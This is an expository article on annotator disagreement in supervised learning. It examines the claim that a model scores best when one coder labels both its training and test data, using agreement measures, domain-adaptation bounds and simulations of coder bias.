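# Why supervised learners copy the annotation style of their training coders, and what happens when someone else labels the test set

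## Training coders, test coders and the claim about matching them

Supervised learning builds a program from examples that people have labelled. A person, called a coder here (other writers prefer annotator, rater, assessor or labeller), gives each text, image or other item an answer, called a label. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that reproduces those labels and extends to new items. Even equally competent coders differ in how they judge, so it can matter which coder labelled the examples and which coder later checks the program's output.

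Two equally expert radiologists at the Policlinico Umberto I, a hospital in Rome, read mammography reports written in Italian and marked every passage about one of nine concepts, such as follow-up therapies or the description of a prosthesis. Before starting, they marked 20 reports together to agree on what the concepts meant. *On the Effects of Low-Quality Training Data on Information Extraction* (Marcheggiani and Sebastiani, 2015) reports that one radiologist still marked 15.7 per cent more passages than the other, and that these passages contained 15.6 per cent more words on average.

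Suppose a program learns from the radiologist who marks more, and the other radiologist scores it. The program will tend to mark long passages too, and the scorer will count the extra words as mistakes. If the first radiologist had scored the same output, many of those words would have counted as correct.

### What a test score measures

The alternative to learning from examples for a task like this one is to write the rules by hand. Esuli, Marcheggiani and Sebastiani, who built a system for the Rome reports, judged this too laborious because a radiologist and a language engineer have to write the rules together. Marking passages takes much less work.

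The algorithm learns from a training set of marked reports. Developers hold back other marked reports as a test set, run the finished program on them and compare its markings with the existing ones. They often call the existing markings the gold standard or the correct answers, but a person made them. Sometimes an outside fact can settle who is right, as when a biopsy shows whether a lump was malignant. No such fact settles where the description of a follow-up therapy begins and ends in a paragraph, so the test score for that task can only measure how closely the program agrees with whoever marked the test set.

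The training coder is the person who labelled the training set, and the test coder is the person who labelled the test set. The setting is matched if the same person labelled both sets and crossed if two different people did.

### Annotation style and other reasons for disagreement

Annotation style is the consistent way a coder's judgements differ from other coders'. For example, a coder may mark longer passages or call borderline cases positive. An algorithm can learn such a habit only if it shows up regularly in the training examples. A coder's style need not follow from the group they belong to. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of how coders and texts jointly shape labels, attributes much of the variation to individual differences on particular items, more than to coders' characteristics alone.

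Coders also disagree for reasons other than style. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, list sloppiness and missing context alongside subjectivity. Some errors are random slips that nobody could predict from the example, such as a tired coder clicking the wrong box. Researchers can estimate how common these slips are by having people label the same items twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, did so with 16 crowdworkers, using 50 items from each of four language tasks and a gap of two weeks. The coders repeated their earlier label 74.2 per cent of the time, while two different coders agreed with each other 66.7 per cent of the time. The researchers had deliberately chosen items that people disagree about, so both figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary text. Even so, the gap between the two figures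 is small, so a disagreement between two people does not necessarily reflect a difference in style.

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed sorting items by the two kinds of agreement. They suggested that when coders disagree with one another but each stays consistent, the cause is probably a real difference in perspective, and that when coders also contradict themselves, the item is ambiguous or the work is poor. Their own experiment did not support this scheme. Two experts could barely agree on which items were subjective and which were ambiguous, and their judgments did not explain the pattern of agreement. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) is more encouraging for the idea that coders have a stable style. It treats each coder's labels and explanations as something a model can learn, though its evidence comes from two datasets with four recurring coders each.

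Differences between coders also come from their written guidelines. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, which encourages coders to bring their own views, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one given view. If one team's instructions tell it to include the date in every marked passage and another team's do not, the teams will differ consistently, but new instructions would remove the difference. Style is the difference that remains when coders have the same instructions, as the Rome radiologists did. An algorithm cannot distinguish differences in style from differences in instructions and will learn either one.

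Finally, the examples themselves can change. A program trained on reports from one hospital may do badly at another because the patients or the machines are different, even if the same radiologist labels everything. Moving to a new hospital changes how often each sort of example x turns up. Replacing the coder changes the labelling rule, P(y|x), which is the probability that a given coder assigns label y to example x, and can leave the mix of examples untouched.

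### Measuring agreement: kappa, F1 and Dice

The simplest measure of agreement between two coders is the share of items to which they give the same label. When one label is very common, this measure makes the coders look more reliable than they are. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* describes a domain where 95 per cent of utterances are statements and 5 per cent are requests for information. Two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 90.5 per cent of the time.

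Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With P(A) for the observed rate of agreement and P(E) for the rate expected by chance,

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)).

Artstein and Poesio work through an example with 100 utterances. Coder A labels 30 of them statements and 70 requests, while coder B labels 40 statements and 60 requests. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so the observed agreement, P(A), is 0.7. By chance, both would say "statement" with probability 0.3 × 0.4 and "request" with probability 0.7 × 0.6, so the expected agreement, P(E), is 0.54. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

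Kappa does not separate disagreements caused by coding style from those caused by carelessness, so the Rome radiologists' kappa of 0.742 does not show how much of their disagreement came from each. A high kappa also does not mean the coders are right. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. James (2026) adds in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that biased or oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement.

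F1 measures overlap, and it suits tasks in which most of the material carries no mark at all. Say that a coder marks four words in a sentence and a program marks six, including all four of the coder's. There are four true positives (TP), two false positives (FP) and no false negatives (FN). Precision, the share of the program's marks that the coder shares, is 4/6. Recall, the share of the coder's marks that the program found, is 4/4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

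F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 8 / (8 + 2 + 0) = 0.8.

If the program had marked the four words and the coder had marked the six, precision and recall would swap and F1 would still be 0.8. Because F1 is the same either way, it can also compare two people. On an early set of the Rome reports, Esuli and colleagues found an F1 of 0.794 between the two radiologists and 0.776 between their program and a radiologist.

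The scores depend on what researchers count. James describes the usual practice as counting whole passages and requiring an exact match. Marcheggiani and Sebastiani instead count every word and every gap between words. This gives partial credit for partial overlap and makes it possible to compute kappa, which requires a count of the places that both coders left unmarked. With several concepts to score, researchers either pool all the counts before computing F1 (microaveraged F1) or compute F1 for each concept and take the mean (macroaveraged F1). Macroaveraging gives rare concepts as much weight as common ones.

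People who work with images tend to call the same score Dice. If one doctor's outline of a tumour covers 100 pixels, another's covers 80, and the two share 72, Dice is 2 × 72 / (100 + 80), which is again 0.8.

### The claim of 2014 and 2015

Researchers in e-discovery, the search for relevant documents in a legal dispute, had already asked what happens when the wrong person labels the training data. Webber and Pickens (2013), in *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*, noted that the people who label example documents are often not the people whose idea of relevance is authoritative, and they measured the resulting loss of accuracy. One of their coders was an expert and the other a junior, so a reader could attribute any loss to the use of the junior.

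Marcheggiani and Sebastiani rejected that explanation in the 2014 version of their paper and repeated the argument almost word for word in 2015. They agree that a program should score higher when the authoritative coder has labelled its training data, but they think this is because learning algorithms "replicate the subjective annotation style of their supervisors", not because this coder has more experience or makes fewer errors. They therefore expect higher accuracy whenever the same person labels the training and test data, "irrespective of how experienced, or senior, or reliable, they are".

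They derive this from the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Under this assumption, a developer draws labelled reports at random from one large stock, with no draw affecting the next, and uses some for training and the rest for testing. Any regularities in the training reports, including the labeller's habits, will then also hold in the test reports, apart from chance differences. When a second coder labels the test set, the labels no longer come from the same stock, even if the reports do, so the assumption fails. The assumption explains only why copying the labeller's habits improves test accuracy when the same coder labels both sets. The copying itself happens because the algorithm fits a rule that minimises error on the training labels.

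Marcheggiani and Sebastiani therefore define the authoritative coder as whoever labelled the test set, because that person's judgements decide what counts as correct. This unusual definition does not depend on rank. If an intern labels the test set and a professor labels the training set, the intern is the authoritative coder, and the program may score lower for having learned the professor's habits. The definition assumes exactly one such coder, though the two researchers concede that some organisations have no single authoritative coder because several people are equally qualified.

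Their wording did not always match their definition. In 2014 they called the other person the "alternative coder" and wrote that relabelling by the authoritative coder would make the training data different. In 2015 they called the same person the "non-authoritative coder" and wrote that relabelling would make the data more reliable. Both versions have "low-quality" in the title, although the two radiologists were equally expert, according to the abstract of the journal version, *On the effects of low-quality training data on information extraction* (2017). In a short account for general readers in 2018, Marcheggiani and Sebastiani described the authoritative person as the one who would ideally have labelled the training data if time and money allowed. That person is the test coder only if the organisation had them label the test set. If someone else labelled it, a higher score does not necessarily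 mean a more useful program.

### Three parts that evidence can test

The claim runs together three statements, and each could be true or false without settling the others:

- (a) Learners copy style: a program's output shows the habits of its training coder.
- (b) Crossing the coders lowers accuracy: on the same test set, a program scores worse if someone other than the test coder labelled its training data.
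- (c) Seniority and reliability do not matter once the comparison allows for matching.

A program that copies its training coder does not always score lower when someone else labels the test set. The two coders may differ too rarely to affect the score, or the copied habit may have little effect on the chosen measure. A program that marks too much loses precision but gains recall, and in the mammography experiments the size of the loss depended heavily on which radiologist labeled the training set. A lower score does not prove copying either, since many random errors in the training labels can also reduce accuracy. Evidence for copying has to come from the program's output, for instance from whether it marks longer passages after learning from a coder who does.

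The statement about seniority and reliability is the boldest, and it combines two different things. A coder's seniority affects a program only through the labels the coder produces. Reliability is a property of those labels. It includes self-consistency, meaning how regularly coders apply their own labelling rule, and a coder with little of it gives the algorithm contradictory examples to learn from. The definition of the authoritative coder settles whose labels count in the scoring, but not whose labels make the best training data. If a test coder labels erratically, a steadier colleague with nearly the same rule might produce training labels that lead to a better score against the test coder's own labels. Marcheggiani and Sebastiani name self-consistency as the likely reason why one radiologist's matched scores were higher than the other's. An experiment that tests the statement has to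 vary reliability and matching separately. Having a junior coder instead of an expert label the training set, while the expert still labels the test set, changes both at once.

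## Why minimising training error copies the coder

In a made-up task, every item has a severity x, and the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Coder A labels an item positive when x is above 0.5, and coder B does so when x is above 0.6. They disagree only on the 10 per cent of items between those cut-offs, and no outside fact shows which cut-off is right.

If A labels the training set, each training example is a draw from P(x)P_A(y|x), where P(x) is the distribution of items and P_A(y|x) is the probability that A gives item x the label y. If A always gives the same item the same label, this probability is always 0 or 1. A learning algorithm searches a family of candidate rules for the one with the lowest average loss on the training set, where loss is a penalty for departing from a recorded label. The recorded labels are all A's, so neither the truth nor B's opinion enters the calculation.

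### The rule with the lowest loss

The simplest penalty, 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Among many examples with the same x, a rule that outputs the label k is right as often as A chooses k, so its average loss is 1 − P_A(k|x). That loss is lowest when k is the label A gives most often. With two labels, the best rule therefore outputs "positive" wherever P_A(positive|x) exceeds one half and "negative" everywhere else. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, informally treat the output of this rule as the true label under a given distribution. In that sense each coder has their own "true label", and an algorithm with enough of A's examples learns A's. In the severity task, the algorithm puts its cut-off at 0.5.

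Finding the rule with the fewest errors is computationally intractable for most useful families of rules, as Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), so developers usually minimise a smoother loss. A common choice is cross-entropy. The model gives each label k a probability q_k, and the loss is −log q_y, where y is the recorded label, so a confident wrong answer costs a great deal. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, work out the average. If the labels for an item follow the probabilities p, the expected loss is

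H(p, q) = −Σ p_k log q_k,

and its gradient with respect to the model's raw scores is q − p. Training moves the scores against the gradient. Suppose that A calls 70 per cent of some group of look-alike items positive, while the model currently gives them a probability of 0.5. The gradient is −0.2, so training raises the probability, and the pressure disappears only when it reaches 0.7. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh take p to be the spread of votes from many people on one image. The algebra is the same when p is a single coder's P_A(y|x), and the model with the lowest cross-entropy then reproduces A's tendencies at every x, including how often A wavers.

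Their experiments agree with the algebra. They trained one set of models on the full spread of votes for each photograph in CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by many people. They trained a second set on one label per photograph, drawn at random from the votes on each pass. On held-out photographs, the average cross-entropy against the human votes was 0.510 for the first set and 0.505 for the second, a difference well within the variation between runs.

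### What the i.i.d. assumption adds

The copying does not depend on the i.i.d. assumption from which Marcheggiani and Sebastiani derive it, because the derivation above did not need the test data. Suppose that A labels only items with a severity above 0.4, so that the training set no longer resembles the items the program will classify. The algorithm still minimises its loss on A's labels and still finds the cut-off at 0.5. It would do the same if the items were in date order or if the same patients appeared many times.

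The assumption matters for a different step, inferring a good test score from a good fit. Ben-David and colleagues describe the standard result that if training and test data come from one fixed distribution, a model's error on the training sample is close to its true error. This also requires that the family of rules is not too rich for the number of examples. Without the assumption of a shared distribution, we cannot infer a model's test score from its fit to A. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues make the same point about labelling mistakes in *When Annotators Disagree*. Training data with wrong labels do not come from the distribution of items and true labels, so guarantees about accuracy on true labels no longer apply.

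Having a different coder label the test set breaks only the "identically distributed" half of the i.i.d. assumption. The training examples come from P(x)P_A(y|x) and the test examples from P(x)P_B(y|x), but the draws can still be independent. Cai and Wei call this posterior drift and give crowdsourcing as an example, where a developer has many labels from the public and a few from experts.

In medical imaging, a change in how the data are labelled is called annotation shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, use the term for any change in P(y|x) between training and test data, such as a different grading scale or a switch from senior radiologists to trainees. They see no clear remedy without assumptions about how the coders differ, and warn that hospitals may have to recalibrate the labels or redo some. They think collecting more unlabelled scans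 is unlikely to help. When people draw outlines by looking at an image, a model trained on the outlines "will attempt to replicate the (most often manual) annotation process", and more raw images contain no information about that process. For the same reason, a developer who compares only the training and test images will not notice that the coder has changed.

### How far a copy of A is from B

Write d(f, g) for the share of items on which two sets of labels f and g differ. This disagreement rate behaves like a distance. It is zero when the labels are the same, it does not depend on the order of f and g, and it obeys the triangle inequality. To see why, take a model h that has learned from A. On any item where h differs from B, either h differs from A or A differs from B, because otherwise all three would match. Hence d(h, B) can be no larger than d(h, A) + d(A, B). Applying the same argument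 to the items where A differs from B gives a lower limit, and together

d(A, B) − d(h, A) ≤ d(h, B) ≤ d(A, B) + d(h, A).

As h copies A more closely, d(h, A) shrinks and both limits move towards the rate at which the coders disagree. In the severity task, a perfect copy of A has an error of exactly 10 per cent against B. A copy with its cut-off at 0.52 has an error of 2 per cent against A and 8 per cent against B, the lower limit. If the cut-off is 0.48 instead, the error against A is still 2 per cent, but the error against B is 12 per cent, the upper limit. As better algorithms and more of A's labels improve the copy, its error against B approaches 10 per cent rather than zero.

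The inequality also yields a condition under which matching must win. Let h_A and h_B be models trained on A's and on B's labels. The error of h_A against B is at least d(A, B) − d(h_A, A), so h_B scores better against B whenever

d(h_A, A) + d(h_B, B) < d(A, B).

Swapping the letters gives the same condition for a test set that A has labelled. If the two models' errors against their own coders add up to less than the coders' disagreement, the model trained on the labels of the coder who labelled the test set has the lower error in both cases. If the sum is larger, the inequality does not determine which model has the lower error.

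How often two coders disagree depends on the items they see. In a clinic that receives only borderline cases, with severities spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.7, A and B would disagree on a third of them. Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, call this a gating effect. They simulated two labellers with different thresholds and moved a window of inputs along the scale in equal steps. The distance between the resulting datasets jumped when the window reached the region where the labellers disagreed. A model trained on one coder's labels and tested on the other's may therefore lose little accuracy in one hospital but a lot in another, even with the same two coders.

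These limits hold for error rates but not always for other scores. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman prove in *Learning from Multiple Sources* (2008) that squared error obeys the triangle inequality only up to a factor of two. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that cross-entropy does not generally obey it at all. The distance 1 − Dice also violates it. Suppose one coder marks only the first word of a phrase, another marks only the second, and a program marks both. The coders' marks don't overlap, so the distance between them is 1, but the program is only 1/3 away from each coder. When researchers report F1 or Dice, the limits suggest what to expect but don't guarantee it.

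### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

The upper limit is a special case of a result from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one kind of data and have to work on another. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that has learned from existing users' email and must now serve a new user. They define a domain as a distribution D over inputs together with a labelling function f. For a model h with error ε_S(h) on the source domain, where it was trained, their Theorem 1 limits the error on the target domain:

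ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(D_S, D_T) + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}.

Here d₁ measures how much the inputs differ between the domains, and the last term is the difference between the two labelling functions, averaged over whichever domain gives the smaller value. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a bound of similar form and interprets it to mean that a small source error, similar inputs and similar labelling functions are together sufficient for success.

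Ben-David and colleagues expected the difference in labelling to be small in practice and devoted most of their paper to the difference in inputs. With crossed coders, only the labelling differs. The inputs come from the same P(x), so d₁ is zero and the last term becomes d(A, B), which leaves the upper limit from the triangle inequality. Crammer and colleagues had studied this case two years earlier, with one distribution of inputs and a separate labelling function for each source of data.

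A later bound in the 2010 paper replaces the difference in labelling with a quantity λ, the combined error on both domains of the best single rule in the family. If λ is large, no rule does well on both. In the severity task λ is 0.1, which any cut-off between 0.5 and 0.6 achieves. No cut-off can do better, because d(h, A) + d(h, B) is at least d(A, B) by the triangle inequality. A compromise at 0.55 has an error of 5 per cent against each coder. Developers cannot work out λ from A's labels alone, since it also depends on how the test coder would label the data. Ben-David and colleagues assumed λ was negligible in their own experiments on product reviews.

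An upper bound doesn't establish that testing on a different coder's labels does any harm, because the loss could still be zero. Venkatesh and colleagues supply a lower bound. They too fix P(x) and treat each coder as a different P(y|x), and they prove that the distance between two coders' datasets equals their disagreement rate when each coder always gives the same item the same label. The gap between training on one coder and testing on another is then at most a statistical error, which shrinks with more data, plus the largest disagreement rate among the coders, which does not. They also show that for some sets of coders, no algorithm can guarantee an expected gap of less than half that disagreement rate, however many examples it has. In the example of coders A and B, the compromise cut-off's 5 per cent error is exactly half their 10 per cent disagreement rate.

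### Comparing scores when one coder is erratic

So far A has applied the cut-off at 0.5 without error. If A instead flips 20 per cent of labels at random, while B remains perfectly consistent, A labels items above 0.5 positive 80 per cent of the time and items below it positive 20 per cent of the time. The most likely label at each x is the same as before, so with enough data an algorithm that minimises 0–1 loss still puts its cut-off at 0.5. Bucarelli and colleagues list 0–1 loss among the losses that are robust to label noise.

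This model matches only 80 per cent of A's own labels, because nobody can predict which labels A will flip, but it still matches 90 per cent of B's. The coders now agree with each other on only 74 per cent of items. Their cut-offs give the same answer on nine tenths of items, and the coders agree on 80 per cent of those. On the remaining tenth, they agree only when A flips the label, which happens 20 per cent of the time. A model that has learned from B therefore matches 100 per cent of B's labels and 74 per cent of A's.

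| Training coder | Accuracy against A's labels | Accuracy against B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| A (cut-off 0.5, 20% random flips) | 80% | 90% |
| B (cut-off 0.6, no flips) | 74% | 100% |

A model trained on A's labels would score 80 per cent when tested on A's labels (the matched setting) and 90 per cent when tested on B's (the crossed setting), even though it has learned A's cut-off. It scores lower against A because A's labels are harder to predict, and no model can exceed 80 per cent against them. The higher crossed score therefore does not show that matching is unimportant or that the model has picked up B's style.

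A fair comparison keeps the test coder fixed and changes the training coder, which means reading down a column of the table. Against A's labels, the rule trained on A scores 80% and the rule trained on B scores 74%. Against B's labels, the rule trained on B scores 100% and the rule trained on A scores 90%. With unlimited data, the rule trained on the test coder's labels can't do worse than the other, because training picks the rule with the lowest possible error against the coder who supplied the labels. The two rules tie if the coders have the same most likely label for every item. For instance, if A used B's cut-off of 0.6 and still flipped a fifth of the labels, training on A would give the same accuracy as training on B.

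The claim that accuracy falls when a model is trained on one coder's labels and tested on another's therefore applies to different models tested on the same labels. It can fail when one model is tested on different coders' labels, because each coder's random slips set a separate limit on the score. These slips also lower the agreement between sets of labels. If A labelled the whole set again, the two versions would match on only 68 per cent of items, less than A's agreement with B, even though A's style would be the same both times.

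### Which habits a model copies

A model can copy a habit only if something in the input predicts it. The model learns A's cut-off because it depends on x, while A's random flips are unrelated to x and average out. Other habits depend partly on information the model doesn't see. For example, a doctor may call a scan positive more often after reading a worrying patient history. If the model sees only the scan, P_A(y|x) averages over patients with and without such a history, and the model learns only the average tendency. If the family of rules is too simple to express a habit, the algorithm picks the closest rule available.

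In a control experiment, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh removed the link between votes and input by keeping each set of votes in CIFAR-10H intact but assigning it to the wrong photograph. The overall amount of disagreement stayed the same, but accuracy fell to 12 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes.

Whether random slips average out depends on the algorithm. A nearest-neighbour rule, for example, gives each new item the label of the most similar training item. It makes no errors on its training set because it memorises A's slips along with A's cut-off, so about a fifth of its answers on new items are the reverse of what A's cut-off would give. It scores 74 per cent against B and 68 per cent against fresh labels from A. The same rule trained on B's labels scores 74 per cent against A, so the crossed model beats the matched one on A's own test set, and more data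 would not change that. The condition derived from the triangle inequality offers no guarantee here, because the two models' errors against their own coders add up to 32 per cent, which is more than the coders' 26 per cent disagreement. With unlimited data, matching is sure to win only if the algorithm learns the most likely label for each item instead of reproducing individual slips.

Choosing the most likely label exaggerates a coder's tendencies. Suppose that A calls 60 per cent of a group of look-alike borderline items positive. The rule with the lowest 0–1 loss calls all of them positive. It agrees with A on 60 per cent of the items, whereas a rule that answered "positive" at random 60 per cent of the time would agree on only 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If another coder calls 45 per cent of the same items positive, a model trained on that coder's labels will call none of them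 positive, so a difference of 15 percentage points between the coders becomes a difference of 100 between their models.

A model trained with cross-entropy keeps the 60 per cent as a probability, but the exaggeration returns when a developer turns probabilities into labels by choosing the more probable one. Image experiments have measured this amplification. A model can therefore show its training coder's style more strongly than the coder does, which makes copying easier to detect. The amplification can also make the drop in score on another coder's labels larger than the difference between the two coders would suggest.

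### Several coders in one training set

Many training sets contain labels from several people, so the model learns from a mixture of their labelling rules, weighted by how many items each person labelled. Suppose a coder C, with a cut-off at 0.7, joins the severity task, and each of the three coders labels a random third of the items. Between 0.5 and 0.6 only A labels items positive, so a third of the labels there are positive. Between 0.6 and 0.7 both A and B do, so two thirds are positive. A model trained with cross-entropy learns these fractions. A model that minimises 0–1 loss learns the majority label, which puts its cut-off at 0.6, so it scores 100 per cent against B's labels and 90 per cent against A's or C's.

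The model follows the majority of labels, so one coder who labels most of the items can set its style even when three people supplied labels. If A labels 60 per cent of the items and B and C label 20 per cent each, then 60 per cent of the labels between 0.5 and 0.6 are positive, and the model learns A's cut-off exactly. It then scores 80 per cent against C's labels.

Developers often have several people label each item and keep only the majority vote. In the severity task, this again gives a cut-off of 0.6 and discards the fact that coders disagreed on some items. On CIFAR-10H, models trained on majority votes had a cross-entropy of 0.728 against the human votes, compared with 0.510 for those trained on the full spread, although their accuracy was only about one percentage point lower. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained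 on majority labels inherit a bias against the views of minority coders. This follows from the loss, because a coder who is always outvoted has no influence on the most likely label.

Some methods try to correct for the coders' errors before or during training. Bucarelli and colleagues estimate a table of how often coders turn each true class into each other class, using only the agreement between coders. They assume that all coders have the same table and err independently of each other given the true class. The method suits random flips like A's, but its assumptions rule out differences in style. Venkatesh and colleagues instead minimise the loss against whichever coder's labels the model currently fits worst. With A and B in their regular form, that gives a compromise cut-off of 0.55, which neither coder uses.

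### When another coder's labels are the better choice

The case for matching the training coder to the test coder assumed plenty of data. In practice, the test coder may be a specialist with time to label only 50 items, while someone else has already labelled 5,000. Training on the specialist's labels avoids the difference in style but increases estimation error, the error that comes from having too few examples.

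Let B be the test coder, and let f_A and f_B be the rules an algorithm would reach with unlimited labels from A and from B. The cost of the style difference, s, is the extra error against B from using f_A instead of f_B, which is 10 per cent in the severity task. Let e_B(n_B) be the extra error that remains after training on only n_B of B's labels, and let e_A(n_A) be the share of items on which a model trained on n_A of A's labels departs from f_A. By the triangle inequality, the crossed model wins whenever

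e_A(n_A) + s < e_B(n_B).

Another coder's labels are better if they reduce estimation error by more than the style difference adds. In the severity task this rarely happens. When B labels consistently, an algorithm that puts its cut-off halfway between the highest negative and the lowest positive example has an expected error of about 1/(2n) after n labels. With 20 labels that is 2.5 per cent, far below the 10 per cent error from copying A. The crossed model has a lower expected error only if B has labelled no more than a handful of items.

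A problem with a single number per item is unusually easy, however. A text classifier may have to weigh thousands of words, and its estimation error falls much more slowly. Bounds of the kind Ben-David and colleagues use shrink roughly with √(V/n), where n is the number of examples and V, the VC dimension, measures how rich the family of rules is. They worked out the weighting of source and target examples that minimises their bound. If n_T, the number of target examples, is at least V/Δ², where Δ is the total divergence between the domains, the best weighting ignores the source data, even if there is an infinite amount of it. With V = 1,601 and Δ = 0.715, values close to those in their experiments on product reviews, this threshold is about 3,130 target examples.

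For crossed coders who label items from the same P(x), Δ reduces to λ. With a λ of 0.1 between two coders and a classifier of the same size, the switch would come at about 160,000 labels. This figure is an order of magnitude at best, because it comes from an upper bound with its constants dropped, but it suggests that a modest difference in style can be worth tolerating until many labels have been collected. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, from a short course on transfer learning, give a rule based on this comparison. The developer uses only the target data if the estimated divergence exceeds a constant times √(V/n_T), and otherwise pools all the data with equal weight on each example. Applying the rule to coders requires some labels from both of them to estimate λ.

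Crammer and colleagues derived a similar trade-off for many sources. Each additional coder lowers the estimation error and raises the average disagreement with the person whose judgement the model should match. They illustrated this with 100 labelling functions, each defined by two thresholds, and used their bound to choose whose data to combine. Functions with plenty of their own data needed only their nearest neighbours' data, while those with little needed data from more distant ones.

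The style cost can also be zero even when the coders' labels often differ. Cai and Wei analyse coders who have the same most likely label for every item but are not equally decisive about it. They prove that n_A crossed labels then contribute as much as

n_A^((2β + k)/(2γβ + k))

of the test coder's own labels, leaving constants aside. Here k is the number of features and β, between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly the test coder's P(y|x) changes with x. The exponent γ compares the coders on items near the borderline, and it is smaller when the crossed coder is more decisive there. At γ = 1 the crossed labels count in full. With one feature, β = 1 and γ = 2, 10,000 crossed labels are worth only about 250 matched ones. When γ is below 1, as it can be for a steadier colleague who draws the line in the same place, each crossed label can be worth more than one of the test coder's own.

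## Simulations with known true labels

A model trained on a radiologist's labels may score well against more labels from the same radiologist because it has learned to find the relevant passages or because it has learned the radiologist's habits. Researchers can rarely tell which from real data, because people assigned all the available labels. In a simulation, the researcher generates the true labels first, alters some of them to imitate a coder, trains a model on the altered labels and scores it against both the imitated coder's labels and the true ones.

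Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, used this method to test a rule of thumb in computational linguistics. Many researchers took a kappa of 0.8 as a guarantee that hand-labelled data were fit for use and accepted values down to 0.67. The rule came from content analysis, where researchers correlate variables instead of training classifiers, and it was based on the assumption that coders disagree at random.

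### Random slips and an overused label

Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 artificial items. Each had one feature with five possible values and one of five true labels, and each label made up between 17 and 25 per cent of the data. They varied the strength of the relation between feature and label in eight steps, from very weak to very strong. They also created 200 versions of a simulated coder's labels, with error rates that gave kappa values from 0 to 1. To calculate kappa, they had a second simulated coder make the same number of mistakes on the same items. They then trained a neural network on the first coder's labels for 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000 items.

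When the coder's mistakes were random, the network was more accurate against the true labels than against the coder's. It had not learned the mistakes, so the usual test against the coder's labels counted its correct answers on those items as errors, as in the earlier example of a coder who flips a fifth of the labels. The gap grew as the relation between feature and label became stronger.

The result changed when the coder overused the least common label. The network overused it too, so below a certain kappa it scored higher against the coder's labels than against the true labels. That threshold was about 0.55 with a very strong relation. With moderate and strong relations, it was at values that researchers usually tolerate, and with a weak relation it could be above 0.8.

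When a feature barely predicts the label, a coder's overuse of one label can change which label a network outputs. Suppose that items with a given feature value have true labels in the proportions 25, 20, 20, 18 and 17 per cent, and that the coder gives the rarest label to one in ten of the items that belong to the other four. The rarest label then makes up 25.3 per cent of the coder's labels, and the most common true label drops to 22.5 per cent. A network that outputs the coder's most likely label switches to the overused one, and scores 25.3 per cent against the coder but only 17 per cent against the truth. Two coders who made such changes independently would still have a kappa of about 0.81.

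Now suppose the feature is informative, so one true label accounts for 60 per cent of the items and the other four for 10 per cent each. The same habit lowers the main label's share to 54 per cent and raises the overused label's share to 19 per cent. The network still outputs the main label, which matches 60 per cent of the true labels and 54 per cent of the coder's. The coder would have to change more than a third of all other labels to the overused one before the network output that label instead.

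In both examples the same coder labels the training and test data, so a high score can reflect a shared habit instead of skill at the task. More data do not help, and Reidsma and Carletta found the same pattern when they changed the size of the dataset. They also thought such a habit was realistic. In transcripts of conversation, "yeah" can signal agreement or merely that someone is listening, and a coder may strongly favour one reading. If a model trained on that coder's labels beats a model trained on someone else's, part of its lead may come from repeating the coder's mistakes. For a task with no outside truth, such as marking passages in the Rome reports, the inflated part of the score is only agreement with one person's way of doing the task.

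### Looking for patterns in the disagreements

Since slips and habits can produce the same kappa, Reidsma and Carletta recommended examining the disagreements. Their check takes only the items on which two coders differ and tests whether the coders' labels are associated. If one coder often labels rhetorical questions as yes/no questions while the other labels both kinds correctly, that pair of labels will turn up unusually often among the disputed items. An association means that the disagreements contain a pattern a model can learn, but finding none proves little, because the coders may have labelled too few items in common for the pattern to show.

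Two coders never give the same label to a disputed item, so an ordinary test of independence will find some association between their labels even if all the disagreements are random. With only two labels the association is always perfect, since one coder must have said "positive" and the other "negative". It is then more useful to count how often each coder said "positive". If the coders follow the same rule and slip equally often, each will say "positive" on about half of the disputed items, but in the severity task coder A said "positive" and coder B "negative" on every one.

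Neither version can detect a habit that both coders share, because the coders agree on the items it affects. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which examines whether a language model can replace human coders, simulates both individual and shared bias. In some runs, each simulated person tends towards particular labels when making an error. In others, all the people lean towards the same wrong label, and the model sometimes does too.

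### Coders who differ only on hard cases

A coder may have no general preference for a label and still lean one way on hard items. In *Learning with Annotation Noise*, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) assume that all coders agree on easy items and that each flips a coin on hard ones, which can be weighted differently for each coder. They use proofs instead of simulations to study how many easy test items a model gets wrong because of the hard items in its training data.

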